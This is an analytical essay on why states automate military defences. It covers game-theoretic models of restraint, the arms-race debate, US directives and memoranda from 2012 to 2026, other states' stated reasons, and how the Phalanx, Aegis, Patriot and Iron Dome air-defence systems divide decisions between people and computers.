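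If the payoff of automating alone instead rises to 4, and restraining alone is again worth 0, automation yields 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is always one more than the 3p from restraint. The state therefore does better by automating whether or not its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance does not help because a state certain of its rival's restraint would exploit it by automating.

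These results follow from a general rule:

minimum p for restraint = b ÷ (a + b)

Here, a is how much better restraint is than automation if the rival restrains, and b is how much better automation is than restraint if the rival automates. Both are 1 in the first version, and the −4 raises b to 5. In the prisoner's dilemma a is negative, so the rule no longer applies and no level of trust makes restraint the better choice.

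Motives unrelated to the rival, such as the need to cope with the shrinking workforces that Hill and Gerras mentioned, can also change the answer. If automation saves crews worth half a point whatever the rival does, the threshold in the first version rises from 50% to 75%. The danger of accidents between two automated forces has the opposite effect. If it cuts the value of mutual automation from 1 to 0.2, the threshold falls from 50% to about 17%. Officials who take seriously the risk of a flash war (fast, unintended escalation between automated systems) therefore have a reason for restraint even if they don't much trust their rival.

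The game treats automation as one choice, but a state makes a separate choice for each kind of defence. A fast missile reaches the ship in the earlier example after 32 seconds whether a person or a machine launched it, so an automatic mode is worthwhile for that ship whether or not the rival automates. The security dilemma matters more for weapons such as attack drones, where the case for automating depends on whether the rival does.

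### Evidence about which game it is

Two states that are both automating could be in any of the three versions. Their reactions to a rival's restraint would be more informative. A state that learns its rival has held back should slow down in an assurance game, but carry on in a prisoner's dilemma, where that restraint is an opportunity. Historians might one day find records of such decisions in the archives. For now, analysts could check whether a state adjusts its programmes when it receives new intelligence about its rival.

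Two states' willingness to sign a treaty would not show which of the two games they are in. In both games, they prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation, so they would accept an enforceable agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, each would cheat if it expected to get away with it.

Tests could help estimate how much a state would lose if it alone showed restraint. A military could run the same simulated raid many times against the same radars and interceptors, and require human approval in half of the runs. The difference in losses would show how much requiring approval weakens the defence in that engagement. Somebody would still have to judge whether losing a few more radars or ships could lose the war, and that judgement matters more for deciding between 0 and −4.

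For nuclear states, the most promising evidence is Horowitz's argument that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces (those that would survive an attack and hit back), the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. Even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine its deterrent, and nuclear states' war plans already allow for such a defeat. In the game, a secure deterrent keeps the payoff of restraining alone well above −4. A state without nuclear weapons that fears invasion has no such protection and could reasonably use −4.

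Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence for his claim yet, and the claim is about nuclear systems, so applying it to air defence is a further step. Researchers could test it by checking whether states with vulnerable nuclear forces automate earlier and accept more risk than states with secure ones.

AI could also reduce that confidence by helping an attacker find missile submarines and mobile launchers. Horowitz is doubtful, because a launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives, and tracking submarines would need huge numbers of sensors with better batteries than today's. Leaders who believed such tracking worked might still feel pressure to strike first.

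### What outsiders cannot see

The value of p depends on what a state can find out about its rival, and software makes this unusually difficult. Horowitz dealt with the problem in "When Speed Kills" (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the same subject, lists faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices as the two features he concentrated on. The article adds uncertainty about what such weapons will be able to do and how their owners have programmed them. In the game, a state that restrains itself alone loses more when weapons are faster, and uncertainty makes it harder to be confident that the rival will also restrain itself. Together, speed and uncertainty can push a state past its threshold even if neither would do so separately.

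A satellite can count ships and missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries can compare their numbers of tanks and aircraft before deciding whether to fight, but that it is very hard to know whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, looked at loitering munitions, which are drones like the Harpy, and found that governments and manufacturers are often vague about how the targeting works and whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat.

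An outsider who knows how a system operates now may not know how it will operate later. Aegis and Patriot crews can switch their systems to an automatic mode. ECFR's *Flash Wars*, written during United Nations talks in 2018, cites the British Taranis and French nEUROn drones as systems that were close to autonomy. Both could detect targets by themselves. Letting them attack without a human decision would have been an easy next step technically, though their makers had no official plans to do so.

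Suppose that a state needs to be 83% sure of its rival's restraint and is only 60% sure. It watches an exercise in which people approve every shot. A restrained rival would always look like this. If an automated rival could put on the same show 90% of the time, the observer should become only slightly more confident:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 62.5%

If the deception worked only 10% of the time, the figure would be about 94%, which is enough for restraint. The rival may have been honest in both cases, but with software it cannot easily prove that. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz as saying that limits on autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify" by traditional methods.

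Uncertainty about a state's own machines can have the opposite effect, because a commander who cannot predict what a system will do has a good reason to keep supervising it. Horowitz points out that militaries want weapons that work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up control of them. He expects people to overrate a new technology at first and often to trust it too little later. If so, the pressure to automate may be strongest early on, when officials know least about what the systems can do.

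### Whether to call it an arms race

Many people call this pressure an arms race. ECFR argues that once one state uses fast autonomous weapons, even reluctant states will feel they have to follow. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers wrote in an open letter that a race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead.

Scharre disputes the term "arms race". He uses a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, in which competition makes two or more rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7% of its budget. More recently, Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000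 Hours, put the figure at roughly 1% when summarising his view. Scharre regards the contest as an "adoption competition", won by the military whose culture lets it use the technology well.

His best example is the American armed forces' drones. The Air Force and the Army flew essentially the same aircraft from the same company, but their different traditions led them to adopt different amounts of automation. The Air Force employed pilots, who wore flight suits and sat in a cockpit on the ground. The Army cared less about pilots' status and used enlisted operators. It adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier and was more willing to let one person control several aircraft.

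Scharre is right about the money, but spending may be the wrong measure. Doubling the Pentagon's $5 billion in a single year would have increased its total budget by only about 0.7%, and switching an existing battery to its automatic mode costs almost nothing. A state could therefore automate much of its defence without coming near Wallace's threshold. Scharre accepts that there could be an "arms race in speed" like the one biologists describe between predators and prey, in which both become faster and neither gains an advantage.

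His disagreement with ECFR is therefore smaller than the argument over the word suggests. It still matters for policy, because a limit on military budgets would do little to slow this kind of competition, and talk of a race may encourage militaries to skip tests. For example, developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people in April 2000. They were rushed by schedules and funding deadlines, with no enemy involved. A state that fears a faster rival would have one more reason to hurry and might replace a slow defence with one that does not work.

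### What the late adopter gains

A state that waits can copy what works and avoid what doesn't. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader often helps its competitors catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

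Their counterexamples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because both depend on expensive factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice. A latecomer to automated defence may be able to copy the targeting software within months but need years to build enough radars and interceptors. A human-run defence would need most of this equipment too, so a state that buys it early and waits to adopt the software keeps much of the advantage of being late.

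The game can include the time needed to catch up. Suppose the competition lasts ten years, either state can catch up in one year, and a state that restrains itself will automate as soon as it sees its rival do so. If the rival automates at once, the restrained state gets 0 for one year and 1 for the other nine, an average of 0.9. It would have averaged 1 by automating from the start. Automating alone also becomes much less attractive, because it gives 2 for one year and 1 for the next nine, an average of 1.1, whereas mutual restraint gives 3 throughout. The minimum p for restraint falls from 50% to 5%.

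Fast copying also changes the prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint had previously been the wrong choice at any level of trust. If the payoff of 4 for automating alone lasts only one year in ten, restraint becomes the right choice at a minimum p of about 6%. If catching up takes five years, the minimum is 50%. The time needed to copy a rival may therefore matter more than the size of its temporary lead. Officials who say that their country cannot risk being second should say how long they think it would stay second.

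This calculation assumes that the restrained state will notice when its rival automates, and that the rival will not win a war in the meantime. Either assumption may fail. Automation is hard to detect when the change is in software, and a state that takes four years to notice and one to copy is behind for five. An average over ten years is also irrelevant to a state that loses a war in the first year. Waiting therefore addresses the fear of adopting late much better than the fear of being struck first.

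An army that copies a weapon must also learn how best to use it, which Scharre considered more important than having it first. Outsiders can see some of what other armies learn, as Chinese officers do when they study Ukraine's Delta network. It is much harder to copy the experience that teaches crews when to distrust their own system.

### Racing and the risk of war

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether an AI race could itself cause a war. They write mainly about AI that would match or surpass people at nearly everything, but several of their arguments apply to simpler military systems. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time in a crisis. AI also "escapes easy counting", so two states may disagree about which of them is stronger. They could then go to war, each believing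 it had a good chance of winning, when one of them would have backed down if they had compared their strength more accurately.

A state that expects to fall behind permanently might even attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars for this reason, but see several obstacles here. Policymakers may dismiss the threat as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also both have nuclear weapons. A preventive war over an automated air defence is even less likely, because the state that is behind could copy the system within a few years. More plausibly, fear of falling behind could make leaders quicker to shoot in a crisis that began for other reasons, such as one over Taiwan. Schelling's process would then start with more suspicion.

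### Threat inflation and the missile gap

A state can also fear falling behind a rival that is not ahead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimates predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but Kennedy had already asked Congress in March for money to speed up American missile programmes.

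Military AI gives governments even more room for this kind of mistake. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that there are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which matter, that selective figures can support almost any story. A government that is behind has a reason to boast, as Khrushchev did, and a rival military that wants a larger budget has a reason to believe the boast. China's televised demonstration of one operator controlling 96 drones could reflect its real abilities or be advertising.

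Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can cause one, because each country treats the other's investment as a sign of aggression. They quote Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, as saying that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins". A Chinese official who reads this should probably be less confident of American restraint. Rendall and colleagues see no sign so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it. The lack of such signs is some evidence against the most alarming claims, though a country can automate its air defences without wanting superintelligence.

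The reply is that governments also underestimate their rivals, and that underestimating one may do more harm. With a payoff of −4 for restraining alone, a cautious official can admit that the threat is probably exaggerated and still favour automation, because a 20% chance that it is real is enough reason to automate. Better evidence would help such an official more than a reminder about the missile gap. The Americans corrected their mistake about Soviet missiles because satellites could photograph the launchers. There is no comparable way to observe the software in a missile battery, so an exaggerated estimate of a rival's automation could last much longer.

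## What governments have done and the reasons they give

If fear of a faster rival were the main reason for automation, governments would cite it often and automate first where seconds decide the outcome. American officials have cited that fear for a decade, but they also complain about slow paperwork, jammed radios and the cost of fighting cheap drones with expensive weapons. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because an official who wants money from a legislature may find a fast enemy a more persuasive argument than a shortage of recruits. It therefore helps to compare each reason with what the government permits or buys.

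### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's November 2012 directive on autonomous weapons aimed to make failures rarer and less harmful, according to the Federation of American Scientists, because a failure might lead a weapon to attack something its users had not intended. The Pentagon's concerns included human error, faulty software, degraded communications and enemy hacking. When it revised the directive in January 2023, it cited advances in technology, changes in the world and in the Pentagon itself, and its requirement to renew directives periodically. The mention of changes in the world may have been an indirect reference to China, but the announcement did not claim that an enemy had become faster.

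The U.S. Department of Defense's revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request the operator's input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them.

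Some defences can skip this senior review, though not the ordinary approvals and tests. The main exemption applies to a weapon that meets four conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It attacks objects, such as missiles and drones, and not people.
- It intercepts attacks that are "time-critical" or that try to saturate the defence.
- It protects a base with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

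A separate clause exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. Cyber weapons fall outside the directive altogether.

The ship with 14 seconds to decide and the base facing a hundred drones in a minute would both qualify for the exemption. American policy therefore already reflects premise 4 (that a defence which waits for people fails) in the cases that best support it. But the exemption does not cover attacks on people. An American version of the tank that Kendall watched could automatically shoot down an incoming rocket without the senior review, but would need the review if it also shot at the soldier who had launched the rocket.

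The deputy secretary of defense can waive even that review for "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing weapons that work without supervision, but have said that it "may be compelled" to develop them if its competitors do. A government could say this in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

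Another reason in the briefing, unrelated to speed, is that such weapons could keep working where an enemy has cut or jammed communications. In a 2018 paper, the American government also argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and so endanger fewer civilians.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what American forces attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg journalists read it, and NDTV carried their report in June. A new chapter on the future contains perhaps the clearest official version of the second-mover argument. According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

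The chapter describes present practice as "human in the loop", where a person starts each action. It expects a move to systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it, which would put people "on the loop". The phrase "completely autonomous" could mean taking them out of the loop. Other parts of the document are more cautious. They warn against relying on AI without human oversight, mention serious moral and legal dilemmas, and call for ethical guidelines, though the document supplies none. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says that automation cannot replace human thinking.

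When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Read literally, the reply is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. The statement about human involvement also covers only "critical" decisions. But the reply is not a promise about future systems, since the directive does not require a human in the loop and the doctrine anticipates systems without one.

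The argument is an odd fit for this document, because targeting doctrine mainly concerns attacks that American forces plan and start, and an attacker can usually choose the pace. One exception is a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. But ten minutes is much longer than the 14 seconds in the missile example, and an army might save most of that time by passing information along faster. According to the doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, which it can do while a person still approves the shot.

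The Joint Staff, which serves the most senior American officers, said the revisions drew on exercises and war games, among other sources. One participant in futuristic war games has complained that players took the value of speed for granted. If players did the same in the games the Joint Staff drew on, the doctrine may reflect that assumption.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It says that bureaucracy under previous administrations slowed them down while competitors fielded AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Work made a similar remark about authoritarian regimes in 2016 to explain why they might go further than the United States would, whereas the memorandum uses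 the point to justify faster adoption.

This is the fear of adopting late, which has little to do with reaction time. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to "speed of adoption". The stated goal goes beyond keeping up, since Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. That promise and Hegseth's remark that "speed wins" both give Chinese officials less reason to expect American restraint.

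The memorandum retains human control by requiring AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition, and a person who can correct the system only after it has fired arguably would too.

It also gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a further review every year. As of early December 2026, it was not publicly clear whether the Pentagon had issued the update. Congress should know, because the secretary must tell its defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

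Several people tried to influence the new text. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter on 12 June how he would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition that counts the software which combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike as a weapon itself. Otherwise, a military could automate every step up to the launch, leave a person to press the button, and avoid the rules on autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would make smaller changes, but agrees that people cannot settle on what "autonomous weapons" means.

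The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile drafted a law that would make the directive's review process harder to abolish. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would require ways for an operator to intervene, a record of how each system chose its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Yet the senators endorsed autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion.

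The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was about whether the technology is ready. In January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for them, in effect disputing Work's "even if they're bad". In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

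In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor, published a survey on how the Pentagon manages the risks of its AI projects. It covered ten officials, each working on a different project, such as software that identifies targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of them had identified risks in using their systems on operations. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but the results suggest that the Pentagon was short of people to check its systems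 when the president ordered it to speed up.

### Slow approvals and the counter-drone memorandum

In late September 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on defences against drones, followed by a corrected version dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now record any delay or refusal of a request to use such defences as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

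The delays he meant last for months. Before a base can use a new system against drones, various offices must approve its connection to military networks, its radio frequencies, its safety and its legality. The Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, sets out how the memorandum speeds this up:

- A single process should cut the time for network approvals from months to days or weeks.
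- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If an official has not acted on a request after 30 days, the person who made it tells Hegseth's office.

An official who refuses a request must also send a written explanation to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. This probably makes approval more tempting.

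None of these measures removes a person from a decision to shoot, and the memorandum does not change the rules for using the weapons. As premise 4 predicts, the defence fails because it is waiting for people, but here they are lawyers and spectrum managers, who delay it by weeks. Getting equipment to a base five months sooner would not shorten the five seconds its operator needs for each drone. The memorandum also responds to a more ordinary threat than hyperwar. Unidentified drones have been flying over American bases in peacetime, and some commanders have had no approved means of stopping them.

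### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would bring together the American military's scattered drone programmes. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for its creation. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not that any one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

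His other reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, were that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons, and that the United States now needs "both quality and quantity". He also said that the pace of war was changing, but he was comparing it with the pace of the Pentagon's own support process.

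The command's approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". The cost exchange compares what a defender spends to defeat an attack with what the attacker spends on it. If a $1 million interceptor shoots down a $50,000 drone, the defender pays 20 times as much as the attacker, however quickly it launched the interceptor. Cheaper interceptors improve this ratio, but faster decisions do so only if they save ammunition.

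The mission statement comes from a memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under its deadlines, the project's leaders were to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, discuss legal powers with Congress by the end of the year, and send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

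AUTOWARCOM may not be established on that schedule. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command by himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. By December, support in Congress looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. A smaller office is already at work. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes Hegseth's order creating one manager for both offensive and defensive unmanned systems. This arrangement would make it harder for a foreign observer to tell which kind the Pentagon was buying.

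The army's plans are the best guide to what the new emphasis means in practice. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and missile launchers, combat vehicles, reconnaissance, supply boats and machines that clear a path through obstacles. The first are due in the 2028 fiscal year. Few items on the list depend on premise 2, the claim that machine speed decides the outcome. A supply boat doesn't need to react faster than a person can, and a machine that clears minefields is useful mainly because it needs no crew on board.

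Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle of Agincourt, in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated a larger French army in armour. France eventually won the war, as Vincent points out, so the example could support adopting a technology late at least as well as adopting it early.

### China's fear of falling behind

Chinese officials use the word "intelligentised" for warfare in which AI plays a central part. They see it as the successor to mechanised warfare and to "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks and data. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon. It also said the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and warned of technological surprise and a widening generation gap. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China should speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat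 forces.

These statements come from a government that believes it started behind and fears adopting late. Kania's report for CNAS describes Chinese officers who studied American programmes closely and worried that the United States would open up a new gap. One general, Liu Guozhi, warned that others would disrupt any military that failed to disrupt them. These officers were most concerned about the "Third Offset", an American strategy for keeping ahead through new technology, whose main champion was Robert Work. Work was asking what to do if rivals went "to Terminators" while his own strategy gave them a reason to do so. Officials on each side could therefore sincerely say that they were responding to the other.

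Some PLA writers make the argument from machine speed when they discuss a battlefield "singularity". But they write in journals and newspapers, where officers can speculate, and the official texts are vaguer. I think the white paper and Xi's speech are better evidence of state policy, and neither includes the claim that a faster enemy forces China to give up human decisions.

China has a further reason to automate that the United States largely lacks. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own publications criticise officers who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with surprises. An army that doubts its officers in this way may want software to supply the judgement they lack, even when no enemy is forcing them to decide quickly. Relying on the software would also be risky, because the same officers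 would have to notice when it is wrong.

### Russia, Britain and Israel

Vladimir Putin's best-known remark on the subject is also about adoption. In September 2017 he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. He was speaking about AI in general at a school event, so the remark is weak evidence about Russian air defence. In Ukraine, Russia has sent large raids of drones along fixed routes, which suggests that it relies more on numbers than on speed.

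Britain comes closer to the argument from speed. Its 2022 defence AI strategy warned that the speed and quality of AI might decide future conflicts, though the government also opposed weapons that operate without human involvement suited to the context. In 2025 the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors and weapons so that forces can make and carry out targeting decisions faster. Such a network mostly speeds up the passing of information between people, so it could make targeting much faster without removing anyone from the process.

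Israel's main public reason for using AI to find targets has been volume. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system could produce 100 in a day, a rate more than 700 times as high. The Lavender case showed how such a rate can weaken human checks. The system solved an attacker's shortage of targets, which is not evidence that Israel faced a faster enemy. Israel has a much stronger case for needing speed in its defences against rockets and missiles.

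### Why Ukraine automates

Ukraine is the most useful test because its army is fighting for survival and has little reason to automate for show. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, mentions a shortage of soldiers, disrupted communications and the ease of building small drones in huge numbers. It also describes reported strikes in June 2026 by Hornet drones that locked on to targets with no human intervention. Ukraine had first turned to cheap drones because Russia had more tanks and aircraft.

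Jamming alone explains much of the push to automate attack drones. A pilot flies an ordinary attack drone by radio, and the signal is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is low, far from the pilot and close to Russian jammers. If the link fails there, the drone usually misses. Software that has already locked on to the target can finish the attack without the link.

Some invented numbers show how much this could be worth. Suppose that jamming cuts the link on 70% of flights, that a drone with a working link hits 80% of the time, and that a drone without one never hits. The overall hit rate is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, so the unit needs about 4.2 drones for each hit. Now suppose that software lets a drone that has lost its link hit 60% of the time:

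(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 66%

The unit then needs about 1.5 drones for each hit. If a drone costs $500 and the software adds $100, the cost of a hit falls from about $2,080 to $910. Pilots also fly fewer than half as many missions for the same result. Countering jamming therefore also saves money and manpower, which is why the three reasons are hard to separate in Ukraine. The calculation does not include the pilot's reaction time.

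Both armies have also bought large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which is good evidence that they worry more about losing the radio link than about slow human reactions. A jammer cannot affect the cable, but a pilot still steers the drone until impact, so these drones would not have helped if reaction time had been the main problem. The cable limits their range, and they do not ease the shortage of soldiers because each one still needs a pilot. A unit with too few pilots has a better reason to want swarming software.

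Reaction speed matters more when Ukraine is defending, particularly against massed assaults or fast drones. Even then, the Pasika system was quick enough with a person choosing the targets. Ukraine's admirers most praise how quickly it updates its designs. Alpert writes that more than 450 companies are constantly changing their designs, and that a new version can appear in days. Hegseth drew the same lesson at Quantico. An army that updates its drones every week may beat one with faster machines but a five-year procurement cycle.

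On this evidence, I rank jamming first among Ukraine's reasons, with manpower and cost close behind and reaction speed last, except in air defence. The ranking is tentative because it rests on how the weapons work and on press accounts rather than on a Ukrainian government statement of priorities. If it is right, mutual restraint is less likely to halt automation, because Ukraine would still want drones that can finish an attack alone if Russia stopped automating but kept jamming.

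### The reasons compared

In the table, "speed" means reaction time in an engagement, and "mass" means the number of weapons or targets. "None of these" covers the fear of adopting late and impatience with slow approvals.

| State | System or policy | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Exemption for supervised defences in Directive 3000.09 | Intercepting time-critical and saturation attacks | Speed, mass |
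| United States | Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Speed of future warfare and adversaries' AI | Speed |
| United States | Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Bureaucracy at home and competitors' progress | None of these |
| United States | Counter-drone memorandum (autumn 2026) | Slow approvals leave forces unprotected | None of these |
| United States | Autonomous Warfare Command (planned for October 2027) | Adaptable, affordable unmanned forces in large numbers | Cost, mass |
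| China | "Intelligentised" warfare | A new form of war, and a gap behind leading militaries | None of these; speed for some PLA writers |
| Russia | AI in general | Leadership in AI brings power | None of these |
| United Kingdom | Digital targeting web (promised for 2027) | Faster targeting decisions | Speed |
| Israel | AI systems that propose targets | Far more targets than before | Mass |
| Ukraine | Drones that can finish an attack alone | Disrupted communications, too few soldiers, cheap production | Jamming, manpower, cost |

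## Automated defences against missiles, aircraft and drones

American forces began to automate air defence after the mass kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the fear of atomic bombers added urgency, according to CNAS (2021). From the late 1950s, a network of radars and computers called SAGE plotted approaching aircraft and showed its operators which defences were within range, but people still ordered the attack. In 1980 the US Navy fitted the carrier Coral Sea with Phalanx, a gun that can fire without a human order. Armed forces have therefore been acting on premise 4 for more than 40 years, at least where missiles leave a crew only seconds.

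### Who does what in four systems

An automated defence has to detect an object, track it, classify it, assign a weapon to it, fire, and check whether the shot worked. Four well-known systems divide these steps between computers and people in different ways.

| Step | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot | Iron Dome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Its own radar | Ship's radar, combined with other sensors | Battery's radar | Battery's radar |
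| Classify | Computer | Crew, or rules the crew has set | Computer, though operators can query the result | Computer predicts where the rocket will land |
| Assign a weapon | Only one gun to assign | Operator, or the crew's rules | Computer | Computer |
| Fire | Computer in automatic mode, operator in manual | Operator, or the crew's rules | Operator must approve in semi-automatic mode; computer fires unless stopped in automatic | Operator, by most accounts |
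| Assess | Computer | Radar and crew | Radar and crew | Radar and crew |

Phalanx is a gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists every step from search to kill assessment as something Phalanx does by itself. An operator can override it to stop it from engaging a target. But it fires 4,500 rounds a minute and holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of shooting. Rounds can't be recalled once fired, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode.

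Aegis controls a warship's longer-range missiles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, operators usually select the weapon, and the computer calculates when to fire and where the interceptor will meet the target. Crews can also write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for how the computer should treat a detected object with a given speed, height or heading. In automatic mode, the ship fires at any object that fits the rules. This is pre-delegation, because the person who wrote the rule may have made the decision hours before the missile appeared.

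Patriot's two modes differ more. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years as a psychologist studying air-defence crews, much of that time for the US Army. It explains that in semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight, but people have few chances to influence the computer's choices. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot, however, operates in the same airspace as friendly aircraft, which posed little problem for Safeguard.

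Iron Dome, which Israel has used against short-range rockets since 2011, calculates where each rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. By most public accounts, an operator approves interceptor launches against the rest. The computer's most important decision is therefore which rockets to let through. It can make this decision well because a rocket's path depends on physics and can be calculated without knowing who fired it.

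### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that it shared with Iranian fighters. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. The crew's mistake developed in stages:

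1. A sailor queried the aircraft's transponder, which transmits an identity code, and received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. It appeared only once and may have come from a military aircraft at the airfield, because the equipment did not follow a moving target unless the operator adjusted it.
2. He announced an F-14, and the air-defence team accepted this.
3. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. His display would have shown it climbing.
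4. The officer whom the captain trusted to watch the air passed on the report without checking the display in front of him.
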